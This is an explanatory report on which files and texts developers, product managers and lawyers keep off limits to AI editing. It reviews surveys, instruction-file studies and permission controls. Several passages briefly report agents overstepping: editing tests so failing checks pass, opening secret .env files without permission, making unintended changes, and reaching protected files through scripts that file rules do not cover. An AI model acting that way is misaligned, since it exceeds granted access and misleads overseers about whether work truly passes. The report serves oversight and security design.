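# Which files and texts people keep off limits to AI editing, and why

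## What it means to keep a file or text off limits to AI

A software developer may let an AI agent rewrite a function but not edit the production configuration in the next folder. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. A function is a short piece of code with one job, such as calculating the postage on an order. The production configuration holds the settings for the version of the program that customers use, such as which database it connects to, how many requests it accepts and how long it waits for an answer. The configuration is little more than a list of names and values, so it may well be easier to edit than the function, but the developer still keeps it off limits.

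An artifact is any piece of work that someone can edit, such as a source file, a prompt, a contract or a ledger. A quarantine is a habit or rule under which AI may not change an artifact, or may change it only after a person approves. Some quarantines are only habits. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study that included a coding session, describes developers who chose to cut back their agents' permissions without guidance from their employers. A quarantine becomes a no-go rule once someone writes it down in a tool setting, an organisation's policy or a file of instructions for the agent.

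The same few types of file and text come up repeatedly. One is configuration. A related type is the database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database that already holds data, for instance by deleting a column. Secrets are passwords and access keys, which programmers often keep in a file named `.env`. Tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and an agent with permission to edit them can make a failing check pass without fixing anything. A prompt is the text that steers a model inside a product. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, uses plain language to steer an agent working in a project. Outside software, the types include contracts, which set out what the parties owe each other, and court filings, which a lawyer signs and submits to a judge.

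### Degrees of quarantine

The strictest restriction stops the model from reading the file or text at all. This mainly suits secrets, because merely reading them can do damage. When an agent opens a password file, it usually sends the passwords to the company that runs the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One user reported that Codex had opened a `.env` file without permission while investigating a failing test. Others reported that they had no way to hide such files from it.

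More often the agent may read but not write. It needs to see the configuration to write code that works with it, but it cannot save a change. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example script that runs before every edit and blocks changes to `.env`, the folder where a project keeps its history, and the lock file, which records the exact versions of other people's code the project uses. The agent receives the reason for the block and can try another approach. One settings file can ban reading some files and editing others. The agents in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, could edit most files freely, but their settings barred them from reading login keys and cloud credentials and from editing the files that configure the user's command line.

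A looser arrangement lets the model propose a change, such as a new clause or setting, which a person then makes by hand. The loosest form of quarantine lets the model prepare the edit and apply it once a person approves. GitHub (2025) added this approval step to its Copilot assistant for certain sensitive files. According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line version can read files without approval but normally needs explicit approval to edit any file.

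People mix these degrees within a single project. A sample configuration from Zed, a code editor, lets the agent edit anything in the main source folder, forbids edits to `.env`, secrets folders and key files, and requires confirmation for most other edits. One commenter on jedi.be's *AI Can't Touch This*, a short post about file locks in an AI coding tool, suggested even softer hints that range from "avoid changes" to "never change".

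Whether any of these limits holds depends on what enforces it. A sentence in an instruction file is easy to write, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes, but it works only if the model complies. A built-in control is a setting in the tool that blocks an action or asks for approval, regardless of what the model tries to do. Anthropic's documentation likewise says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while permission rules determine what Claude Code allows.

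Built-in controls also have gaps. Claude Code's file rules do not stop a script that the agent runs from opening a protected file itself. Preventing that requires a sandbox, which restricts every process at the operating-system level. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* likewise warns that the editor's approval step for sensitive edits does not prevent files from being read or guarantee that other commands will not change them.

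### The five-level autonomy scale

A scale of automation offers a more general way to describe these arrangements. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published it in 1995, in work on how people cope when they have to take over from a machine. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues adapted it for a survey of software developers in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026). The scale's five levels differ in who decides and who acts.

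| Level | Who decides and who acts | Matching quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | The person decides and acts | May not read; may read but not write |
| 2. Decision support | The AI suggests; the person decides and acts | May suggest |
| 3. Consensual | The AI acts; the result takes effect only after the person signs off | May write after approval |
| 4. Monitored | The AI decides and acts; the person can veto | None |
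| 5. Full automation | The AI decides and acts | None |

Choudhuri and colleagues single out two steps on this ladder. The action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, is where the AI stops advising and starts producing the work. The decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4, is where a person's sign-off becomes optional. A quarantine, as defined above, ends at the decision-making boundary.

The scale doesn't match the permissions exactly. It measures authority over changes, so it doesn't show whether an agent has read a file, which is what a reading ban prevents. If an agent reads a configuration file to learn the name of a database and then uses that name in a function, the configuration stays at level 1 because the agent played no part in editing it, even though it has seen every line. Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the edits. Someone who approves fifty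 in a row without reading them is nominally at level 3 but is working close to level 4.

### What makes an artifact fragile

A fragile artifact is one in which a small wrong change can do large harm, especially if the error is hard to notice or undo. That definition combines several properties that can occur separately. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, lists three similar properties of tasks: criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the outcome) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects). For files and texts, it helps to distinguish four properties.

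1. A small change has a large effect. Turning a time limit of "30s" into "30ms" adds one letter and makes the limit a thousand times shorter.
2. No automatic check catches the error. A program may refuse to start if its configuration is garbled, yet accept a wrong number in the right format. The result is a silent error, a wrong change that raises no alarm when it is made and may surface much later.
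3. The change is hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues contrast deleting a database or sending an email with merely drafting the email.
4. The exact wording binds someone, or someone must answer for it. "May" and "shall" are both good English, and in a contract they create different duties. A lawyer's signature on a filing stays the lawyer's, whoever wrote the text.

Three artifacts might score as follows, where 0 means the property is absent, 1 partly present and 2 strongly present. The scores are rough judgements, meant only to illustrate the idea.

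| Property | Function with good tests | Production configuration | Court filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, large effect | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No automatic check | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard to reverse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Binding wording or personal responsibility | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The configuration gets a 1 for reversibility because the old file can be restored in seconds, but orders lost during an outage may be gone for good. The filing gets a 1 because a lawyer can submit a correction, though the judge may already have read the mistake. Adding up the columns would be unwise because each property needs its own remedy. Better tests help with undetected errors and backups help with irreversible ones, but neither does much about the lawyer having to sign the filing. The scores also depend on the surroundings. For example, the same function would move from 0 to 2 on the second row if its tests were removed.

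### The delegation calculation

A simple sum shows how these properties bear on the decision to hand over an edit:

net gain = time saved − checking time − (chance of error × chance that review misses it × harm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves the developer 20 minutes on an edit and checking the result takes 5. The agent makes an error in 2% of edits and review misses half of them, so 1% of edits contain a mistake that nobody catches. If such a mistake takes 600 minutes to repair, the expected repair time is 6 minutes per edit, and the developer still saves 9. If it takes 6,000 minutes, the expected repair time is 60 minutes, and the developer loses 45. The developer breaks even when a mistake takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, to repair.

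The agent, its error rate and the reviewer are the same in both cases, so a developer can sensibly keep an agent away from the configuration without believing that the agent is worse at configuration than at code. A better model would help, but its error rate on the configuration would have to fall from 2% to 0.5% just for the developer to break even. Better detection can help as much. An automatic test that caught nine in ten of the errors the reviewer misses, without taking extra time, would bring the developer back to a gain of 9 minutes.

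The calculation overstates the case for editing by hand, because it assumes that the developer makes no mistakes. If the developer also leaves an uncaught mistake in 1% of edits, the expected harm is the same either way, and delegation saves 15 minutes however high the stakes. Large harm justifies a quarantine only if the model's edits still contain more errors after review than a person's would. But when an error does 6,000 minutes of harm, an error rate a quarter of a percentage point higher cancels the saving.

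Delegated editing means handing an artifact to a model for a series of changes with little checking between them, so the risk of an uncaught error grows with each change. If each change has an independent 1% chance of introducing an uncaught error, twenty changes have about an 18% chance of introducing at least one. Over-editing, which means changing more of an artifact than the request requires even if the result works, makes checking take longer because the reviewer has more to read.

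Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this problem more fully in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. The worker in their model chooses the probability of delegating a task and the amount of effort to spend on checking. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after finding one. The payoff also accounts for human mistakes. For any fixed amount of checking, it changes linearly with the probability of delegating, so the best choice is almost always to delegate completely or not at all. A slight change in the AI's reliability, or in the worker's skill at spotting errors, can switch the best choice from one to the other. This mathematical result assumes an ideally rational worker, so it cannot show that real developers reason this way, but it does show how a limit can look absolute even when the factors behind it are matters of degree.

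In the same model, Huang and colleagues give the worker and the institution separate gains and losses, and show that delegation can benefit the worker while it harms the institution. For example, a developer who saves an hour may bear little of the harm from an outage. An employer in that position has grounds for a written no-go rule, even if every developer is making choices that are sensible from their own point of view.

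### Three rival explanations

One explanation for why people keep certain files and texts off limits is that they have noticed models make more mistakes in those than in others. If that is right, the limits should fall where experiments find the most damage and loosen as models improve.

Another explanation is that mistakes in some files or texts do more harm or are harder to notice, even though the model may be equally reliable everywhere. These limits could remain even if models improve considerably, but they should loosen when someone adds a test, a backup or a quick way to undo the change.

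People may also want to keep the work for themselves because they enjoy it, see it as part of who they are, or feel accountable for work that has their name on it. Two people with the same file and the same tool could then decide differently about whether to let AI edit it, and they might not change their minds even if the model were flawless.

Accountability can fall under either of the last two explanations. A lawyer who writes every filing by hand for fear of a fine is weighing a harm, so the fine belongs in the calculation above. Another lawyer may do the same out of a belief that signing a text should mean having written it, and no reduction in risk would change that lawyer's mind. Because both lawyers behave the same way, determining which explanation applies requires more than a list of what people keep back. It also requires their stated reasons, a record of how their limits shift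 over time, and measurements of where models go wrong.

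## What surveys and interviews say about where people refuse AI

The fullest record of the reasons people give for keeping work from AI comes from a July 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Oregon State University. They emailed 8,000 of Microsoft's software developers to ask where they wanted AI in their work, where they did not, and why. Three papers draw on the answers, so it is easy to count the same people three times.

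### One survey, three papers

*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reported the first survey results. It kept 860 of 1,193 responses after discarding 152 that were incomplete, 59 with mechanical answer patterns, 98 that failed an attention check and 24 from developers with no experience of AI tools. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) states that it uses the written answers of the same 860 people to work out which AI systems developers want.

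The third paper is *You Shall Not Pass!*, the source of the action and decision-making boundaries described earlier. It describes its survey as following the earlier study's design, but every count is identical to that study's, including 8,000 invitations, 1,193 responses and the same four exclusions. The researchers then dropped 412 of the remaining 860 people because they had written nothing of substance, which left 448 developers in the analysis. Some quotations also recur under the same participant numbers. The three papers almost certainly analyze the same set of answers, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

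The 448 developers make up 5.6% of those invited. They all work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they may well hold stronger views about AI than colleagues who left the text boxes blank. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that Microsoft's enthusiasm for AI makes the remaining refusals more telling. That seems fair, but it doesn't justify applying the percentages to a bank or a hospital.

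For each of two or three types of work, developers said where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split the answers by task into 1,535 responses and sorted each by the highest level of AI autonomy the person would tolerate. Three language models from different companies did the sorting separately under fixed rules, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Two researchers then re-sorted the answers of 67 participants by hand, and their results closely matched the models' (an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect).

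The wording of the questions matters, because someone who hopes for fully automatic testing within three years is describing a future tool and may still refuse to let today's agent change the tests.

### Letting AI act and letting it decide

In 74% of the responses, developers chose level 3 or lower. At level 3, AI may produce the work, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. In another 10%, developers would let AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and in 16% they would leave the task to AI altogether. A quarantine covers every level up to 3, so most responses favored some form of one. But the median response was level 3, so developers typically wanted to approve AI's work rather than keep AI out.

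The researchers also asked developers to rate how much each task mattered, how far they identified with it, how accountable they felt for the result and how much mental effort it took. They then estimated how those ratings and personal traits changed the odds of crossing each boundary. The table gives the main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio below 1 means that a higher rating went with less willingness.

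| Higher rating for | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the task | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Mental effort the task takes | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Experience with AI tools | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | 1.29 (1.01–1.65) |
| Tolerance for risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) |

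Each ratio describes an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average rating to a distinctly high one. For example, a developer with a 26% chance of letting AI decide, the share in the whole sample, would have about a 22% chance if they identified with the task one standard deviation more strongly. This effect and the others in the table are modest.

Accountability and identity both seem to make developers somewhat more protective. Choudhuri and colleagues interpret the results more specifically: accountability governs whether AI may produce the work at all, and identity governs whether it may proceed without sign-off. One developer, reluctant to hand over code review, said that "marking my approval puts my name on it". This interpretation is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. Accountability has a ratio of 0.82 at the first boundary and 0.91 at the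 second, and the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data don't show that it matters more at the first. Nor do they show that identity matters more at the second. Experience with AI and tolerance for risk make developers less protective, and both also raised the level of autonomy that developers accepted overall.

*AI Where It Matters* found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were more open to AI support with it and used AI more. This is compatible with reluctance to hand risky work over to AI, because developers may want AI to check that work but not do it. Accountability predicted openness to AI support only among developers who already enjoyed trying new technology.

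In the overall model, everything the researchers measured, including the ratings, traits and type of work, explained about 7% of the variation in how much AI autonomy developers accepted. The figure rose to 49% when the model also included a personal baseline for each developer. Two developers with the same kind of task and similar ratings can therefore set quite different limits. This is consistent with people keeping work for personal reasons, though the baseline may also reflect differences in circumstances, such as whether a developer works on a payment system or an internal dashboard.

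### Infrastructure work is not the most guarded

Infrastructure and operations work was not the most protected from AI, although it should have been if the fear of breaking something fragile drove most refusals. In this work, developers set up servers, maintain deployment pipelines (the automated steps that carry new code to customers) and monitor live systems.

| Type of work | Examples | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development | p-value |
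|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk | Testing, code review, security | 1.67 | 0.004 |
| Development | Coding, bug fixing, refactoring | 1 (baseline) | – |
| Infrastructure and operations | Deployment, environment setup, monitoring, customer support | 0.79 | 0.053 |
| Design and planning | System design, requirements, project planning | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| Meta-work | Mentoring, stakeholder communication, learning, documentation | 0.33 | below 0.001 |

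The difference between infrastructure and ordinary development just missed significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.053). The printed confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.19 fits badly with that p-value, which would put the upper end near 1.00, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Either way, the estimate shows much less reluctance than developers had about design and human-facing work. Testing and security came out at the top of the table, though their stakes might suggest a place near the bottom.

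Some developers keep AI out of software design partly because a design can be fragile. No automatic test catches a poor architecture, and a team may have built on it for months by the time the problem shows. One developer said that "misalignment here can derail entire projects". Developers who kept AI out of mentoring talked instead about relationships, and better accuracy would not obviously change their minds.

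The survey also provides only indirect evidence about configuration files, because its questions were about tasks rather than specific files. "DevOps", its label for deployment work, covers both harmless tasks, such as reading the log of a failed build, and riskier ones, such as rewriting the file that controls what reaches customers. Work on a configuration file might also fall under environment setup, security or general coding. A developer who bans AI from one production file but welcomes it everywhere else could have an unremarkable score.

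The written answers come closer. Of the 283 people who completed the infrastructure questions, 101 wrote something substantial, and *To Copilot and Beyond* summarises what they wanted:

- About 41% wanted AI to gather evidence when an alert went off, including which recent configuration changes might have caused it.
- About 34% wanted help writing and debugging pipeline definitions, the configuration files behind deployment. They complained that these files were poorly documented and that one wrong assumption could bring down a deployment.
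- About 17% wanted a prioritised list of overdue maintenance, such as old components that need replacing.

Respondents accepted AI help with configuration but refused to give it write access to the live system. They ruled out automatic deployments, unsupervised rollbacks and changes to security policy, and one wrote of AI, "It does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert." The paper reports what percentage of people wanted each kind of help, but not how many insisted on each limit.

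These answers suggest that infrastructure looks ordinary in the statistics because the scale doesn't record how much damage a mistake would do. A developer who lets AI draft a pipeline file but insists on approving it is at level 3, and so is one who lets AI draft a function and reviews it before merging. The median for both types of work was level 3.

Worry about the consequences is a more likely reason for these limits on infrastructure work than attachment to the work. In *AI Where It Matters*, 97% of developers identified with coding, but only 51% with deployment work and 42% with setting up environments. Yet 75% felt accountable for deployment. Developers were also more likely to put privacy and security among their top priorities for AI tools in infrastructure than in development.

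### The reasons developers give

The written answers support all three explanations: that models make errors, that errors do harm, and that people want to do the work themselves. Choudhuri and colleagues chose not to count how often each reason came up, so the survey can't show which is most common.

One reason developers refuse AI is that they distrust its output. They complained of invented facts stated with total confidence, code that nobody could maintain and suggestions that ignored how their own system worked. Some refused to use AI for large-scale refactoring (restructuring existing code) for these reasons. This distrust should weaken as models improve, and the answers date from July 2025, before much of the recent progress in coding agents.

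Other reasons concern the consequences of a mistake. Some developers would not let AI handle sensitive information because they doubted the information would stay secure. Others left decisions about releases and live systems to people, because these require judgement about context and someone has to answer for the result. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, developers wanted AI to write tests, but not to decide what counted as passing, add its tests to the project automatically or certify its own work.

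Craft is another reason people refuse AI. One developer would not let it write code because "That's the part I enjoy". Concern about deskilling, the gradual loss of ability through lack of practice, is partly about craft and partly about harm. Developers wanted to keep learning for their own sake, but one also warned that intellectual offloading leads to "errors that eventually no one understands". If reviewers lose the skill to spot mistakes, they will miss more of them, and the case for delegating weakens even if the model stays the same.

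Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "bounded delegation" for how developers hand over the assembly work around their craft but keep the craft itself and the judgement. They expect developers to delegate more as the tools become more reliable, but to hold on to work they feel they own, because developers defended that work even when they thought AI could plausibly do it. This forecast rests on a single round of questions. In the same survey, developers with more AI experience were more accepting of AI autonomy. That gives some reason to doubt that these limits are fixed, although people who were already comfortable with AI may have used it more.

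### What developers do when someone watches

Surveys record what people say they would allow. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. They recruited participants through professional networks and did not pay them. Most had four years of experience or less.

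One developer had revoked an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. He explained, "maybe you're not right always." Another wanted to review each proposed edit separately instead of accepting a batch, and was alarmed to discover during the session that the agent could run scripts on his machine. He was happy to have AI set up a new project but did not trust it with debugging. These limits were responses to the agent's behaviour more than to any particular file. The first developer set his after experience with the agent, a change that a survey at one point in time would miss.

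Many of the developers in the coding sessions had just told the interviewer that they didn't trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security problems that the task had not spelled out. One of the other 12 admitted that he would not have accepted the same result in his real job. The low stakes of an exercise may therefore explain part of the gap, but a stated limit is still weak evidence that someone enforces it.

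*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 22 developers at the software company SAP in California over four days. SAP employs one of the researchers. The developers were given a list of parts of their job and chose the ones they would most like AI to help with. Nobody chose managing policies or managing and acquiring permissions. The researchers conclude that the developers had no interest in AI support for the security-critical parts of their work.

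That conclusion is too strong to draw from the question. A developer who picks test generation over permissions is stating a priority, which doesn't mean refusing AI help with permissions, and permissions may take up little of the week. Searching code for defects and vulnerabilities, which is surely security work, was among the most popular choices. At most, the result is consistent with developers wanting to keep control of access.

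The developers' diaries of ordinary workdays are more informative. They logged 445 tasks and used AI in 55% of the development-heavy ones, but in only 8% of those built around meetings, messages and mentoring. This resembles the Microsoft result for human-facing work. Here too, though, developers who didn't use AI in a meeting had not necessarily refused to.

### Product managers and their own words

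Product managers decide what a software product should do, and they mostly produce texts such as specifications, plans and announcements. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), Ulloa, Butler and colleagues emailed 5,111 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025, received 885 responses and interviewed 15 people. The respondents are different from those in the developer survey, but both groups work at Microsoft and the research teams overlap, so the evidence is only partly independent.

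Ulloa and colleagues distinguish using AI from delegating to it. Delegation comes before use, when a person decides to transfer responsibility for carrying out a task, or for a decision, to an AI system. The interviews and written answers suggested three influences on that choice: whether the task is part of the manager's professional identity, who will answer for the outcome, and how the manager and their colleagues feel about using AI.

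These managers are sharply divided over using AI for writing. Among those without staff to supervise, 73% used it to draft or refine documents. But one who regarded written communication as a craft said that if AI wrote something, "they're no longer my words", and a former journalist refused to let it dilute a personal voice. The job title and the tool are the same in each case, and the documents are broadly similar. This is the clearest example in these studies of people keeping AI away from their work for reasons unrelated to the damage an error would do.

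Accountability was a less consistent reason to refuse AI. One manager handed a newsletter to AI even though it went out under the manager's name and the manager expected to take the blame for its mistakes. Another would not trust AI output without a quick way to check it, because distributing wrong information in that job had serious consequences. Output quality was also a common worry, and 47% of respondents without staff said it limited their use of AI.

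Colleagues and bosses also influence where people refuse AI. One manager's leaders still expected notes taken by hand, although software could summarise the meeting. Another felt that staff had "no choice but to use GenAI at work". A survey that records only what people hand over to AI may therefore reflect their team's preferences. The study identifies these influences from what people said and does not measure which is strongest.

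### Lawyers

The recent surveys of lawyers are larger than most of the studies above but less useful on this question, because their headline findings measure how much lawyers use AI rather than where they refuse it. Companies that sell information or software to lawyers published all of these surveys.

LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work*, a January 2026 survey of 848 legal professionals in the UK, comes closest to reporting a stated limit. Respondents preferred specialist legal AI for client-facing work with high liability, such as legal research and formal drafting. They more often used general-purpose tools for internal drafts and operational tasks. The company describes this as a clear line between high-risk and low-risk applications, but it is a line between kinds of AI, and 66% of respondents used AI for legal research. LexisNexis sells specialist legal AI, so it has a commercial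 interest in that distinction.

Some lawyers worry about AI errors but evidently use it anyway. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 legal professionals, 39% named inaccurate or fabricated output as their biggest concern, while 69% were using generative AI for legal work or planning to. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of more than 700 lawyers surveyed use AI at work and identifies competition as the main reason firms adopt it.

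Court filings and contracts don't look off limits to AI either. According to *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), from Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least weekly, and the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The use of AI for preparing court filings and reviewing contracts grew by double digits, although most use remained at the "surface level", such as summarising documents. Ironclad's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) ranks contract review as the most impactful use of AI in legal work, but Ironclad sells contract software. Reviewing a contract is also mostly reading, so a lawyer who asks AI to find the risky clauses may still insist on rewriting them by hand.

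## What no-go rules in real projects and products cover

Written no-go rules are better evidence of where people set limits than survey answers, because a rule takes more effort to write and then applies to every session an agent runs in that project. Not all of these rules come from experience, though. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) found that about 41% of the instruction files they examined for Cursor, an AI code editor, appeared within a day of the project itself, and that developers never changed 67% of them afterwards. Some of those rules may have come straight from a template. A written rule also doesn't show how often agents obey it.

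### Where people write the rules

Developers can write a no-go rule in an instruction file, an ignore list or a permission setting.

An instruction file allows the most freedom. AGENTS.md has no mandatory sections or fixed format, as Kearns explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (2026), a guide from the foundation that looks after AGENTS.md. A developer can write anything a colleague would understand, including conditions and exceptions.

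An ignore list names files that an AI tool should not read or send to the model's provider. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends listing `.env` files, private keys and credential files there. It also warns against relying on `.gitignore`, a similar-looking list that most projects already have. That list affects only Git, the program that keeps a project's history. AI tools read files straight from the disk, so they can still read a password file listed in `.gitignore`.

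The tool enforces permission settings, which pair an action with a target. For example, the settings file from *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* blocks edits to a shell configuration file by including `Edit(~/.bashrc)` in its list of denied actions. Such a list can match only what the tool can detect, such as a command, a file path or a web domain.

*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study of labelling files with roles such as "inspect-only", suggests that advising the agent may be enough to improve maintenance work, but perhaps not to prevent changes.

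### Security rules in 481 projects

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many written security rules Claude Code itself could enforce. Yan searched GitHub in August 2026 and kept 481 public projects with a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model then classed 870 of them as security-related, meaning that breaking them could expose or alter data, interrupt a system, bypass a required approval or harm someone's privacy.

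| Kind of rule | Number | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and approval | 290 | One part of the program must never use another part's database code |
| Destructive commands | 248 | Commit and push changes only when asked |
| Secrets | 140 | Never store access keys as plain text in production |
| Personal data | 54 | Never log passwords, bank account numbers or customers' locations |
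| Network traffic | 34 | Programs must run fully offline once validated |
| Other | 104 | Do not use a particular function that runs text as code |

The division of rules into kinds is rough. When a security practitioner sorted a sample into the same groups, the labels matched the model's in an estimated 57% of cases. They often differed because the model had put an approval rule under destructive commands. Many of the rules restrict an action, such as pushing code, without protecting any particular file. Others protect specific files or data, such as a rule in one project that let the server program read the field holding locked portfolio amounts but never write to it.

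Yan then checked whether Claude Code already had a built-in control that could fully apply each rule without extra code. It did for only about 4–16% of the rules, depending on how closely the control had to match. On the strict standard, which rests on 180 items that two security practitioners labelled independently, the figure was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%).

Two of the rules show why the figure is so low. "Do not run rails credentials" bans a command that handles stored passwords in programs built with Rails, a web framework. A permission setting can block that command by matching its text. "Never commit secrets or tokens" is harder to enforce, because committing, which means saving a change to the project's history, uses the same command whether the change contains a password or a corrected typo. Claude Code's permission settings do not inspect the contents of the files, so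 they could stop the secrets only by blocking every commit, including ordinary work. A developer who wants to enforce the rule has to add another tool, such as a scanner that searches each change for anything resembling a password.

A ban on editing a named folder is much easier to enforce, because a permission setting can match the path. The 4.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many bans on particular files a developer could enforce. A rule without a matching control may also be protected elsewhere, for example by a scanner that Yan's study could not detect. The more practical problem is that neither CLAUDE.md nor Claude Code shows which rules have a control behind them, so a developer can write "never" and reasonably assume that something will prevent the action.

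The study has other limits. Yan's extraction method caught 66.3% of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full, and it tended to miss rules phrased as flat statements. Most of the projects were also new and little known. Projects created in 2025 or 2026 supplied 93% of the security rules, and 58% of the projects had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Large companies with long-lived systems may write quite different rules.

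### How common such rules are

Two larger collections suggest that security is a minor subject in most instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, gathered 2,303 files from 1,925 projects and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. In that sample, 14.8% of files had security content, while 75.9% had instructions about testing. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 Cursor rules files and coded 65 by hand. About 4.4% of the coded instructions concerned security or access control.

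These percentages measure different things. A file with one security rule among fifty instructions counts fully towards the 14.8% but barely affects the 4.4%. Both percentages include advice on writing secure code, such as checking user input, even though it puts nothing off limits. Both leave out no-go rules with other purposes, such as a ban on editing someone else's code.

Yan's search found at least one security rule in 201 of the 481 projects, or 42%. That is far above 14.8%, probably because Yan counted single sentences and included rules about when to commit or push, which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues would have classified under development process. The rules were unevenly spread. The median among the 201 projects was two, but one project had 78, and the five projects with the most rules accounted for 24% of the total. Most projects apparently have no written security rules, although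 the extraction method must have missed some that do.

In Sun and colleagues' collection, 68.5% of the projects had a single contributor, and many looked like experiments. Such projects may have no production database to protect, so a lack of no-go rules doesn't necessarily mean that their developers trust AI.

### Which files and texts the rules name

None of these studies counts which files developers put off limits. The best evidence on that comes from advice and examples, which show what experienced people think worth protecting but not how often projects do it. GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md* draws on a review of more than 2,500 public instruction files and reports that "Never commit secrets" was the most common helpful constraint. It recommends sorting actions into those the agent should always do, those it should ask about first and those it should never do. *Lesson 15*,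 a tutorial on Addy Osmani's website, includes a sample "Do Not Modify" list with reasons. Together with OWASP's guidance, they cover these artifacts:

| Artifact | Suggested limit | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Never commit them; keep them out of what the AI tool reads | GitHub, *Lesson 15*, OWASP |
| Copies of other people's code | Never edit | GitHub, *Lesson 15* |
| Lock files | Change only through the package manager; review any change | *Lesson 15*, OWASP |
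| Database structure and migrations | Ask first; generate migrations with the proper tool | GitHub, *Lesson 15* |
| Tests | Do not delete a failing test without permission; review changes | GitHub, OWASP |
| Continuous-integration workflows | Ask first; review changes | GitHub, OWASP |
| Production settings and infrastructure | Do not touch, or review by hand | GitHub, *Lesson 15* |
| Instruction files | The agent needs a developer's approval to change its own | OWASP |

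Continuous-integration workflows are files that list the steps for automatically testing, and sometimes releasing, each change. They often run with access to passwords that the agent doesn't have, so a bad line in one can do more damage than the same line in an ordinary program.

Several of these limits have little to do with AI. A package manager, the program that installs other people's code, writes the lock file, and careful programmers don't edit that file by hand either. They also avoid editing other generated files, because the generator will overwrite manual changes the next time it runs. A developer who adds "only modify via npm install" to an instruction file may be passing on a rule they would also give a new colleague, so such a rule doesn't necessarily show distrust of the model.

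The wish to keep work for oneself is harder to find in these lists, but it appears in the documentation for donttouch, a small experimental tool for marking files as off limits. Besides protecting infrastructure, its listed uses include keeping agents from "fixing" code someone deliberately wrote a certain way, reformatting carefully arranged configuration files, or changing documentation that a person maintains by hand. The tool's makers compare it to a sign and a velvet rope, and say it should not replace human review.

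Some developers list what the agent may edit instead of what it may not. *ANCHOR* (2026), which classifies the constraints that developers give coding agents, includes an instruction to modify files only under one named folder. This puts every other file off limits without listing it, so a count of banned files would miss the restriction.

### Why an old migration is off limits

A ban on editing existing database migrations can make sense even when the agent's code is flawless. *How to AI Code*, a short practitioner's guide by Roel, describes agents that edit existing migrations when they should add new ones. Suppose a project's first migration creates a table called `Users`. It has already run on the production database, which records which migrations have run. A developer then asks an agent to rename the table to `Customers`.

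The agent could open the first migration and replace `Users` with `Customers`, which would leave a tidy, valid script. On a new laptop with an empty database, the script creates `Customers`, so the program works and its tests pass. But the production database already lists that migration as done, so the script is skipped and the table is still called `Users`. The new version of the program then fails when it queries `Customers`. Unless the migration tool checks for altered scripts, nobody may notice the problem until the release.

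The correct change is a new migration that renames the table. The production database runs it once, an empty database runs the old and new scripts in order, and both end up with a table called `Customers`. Making almost the same edit in the old script would be wrong, and that file doesn't show whether it has already run somewhere. An agent could learn the general rule, but being better at SQL would not help it here.

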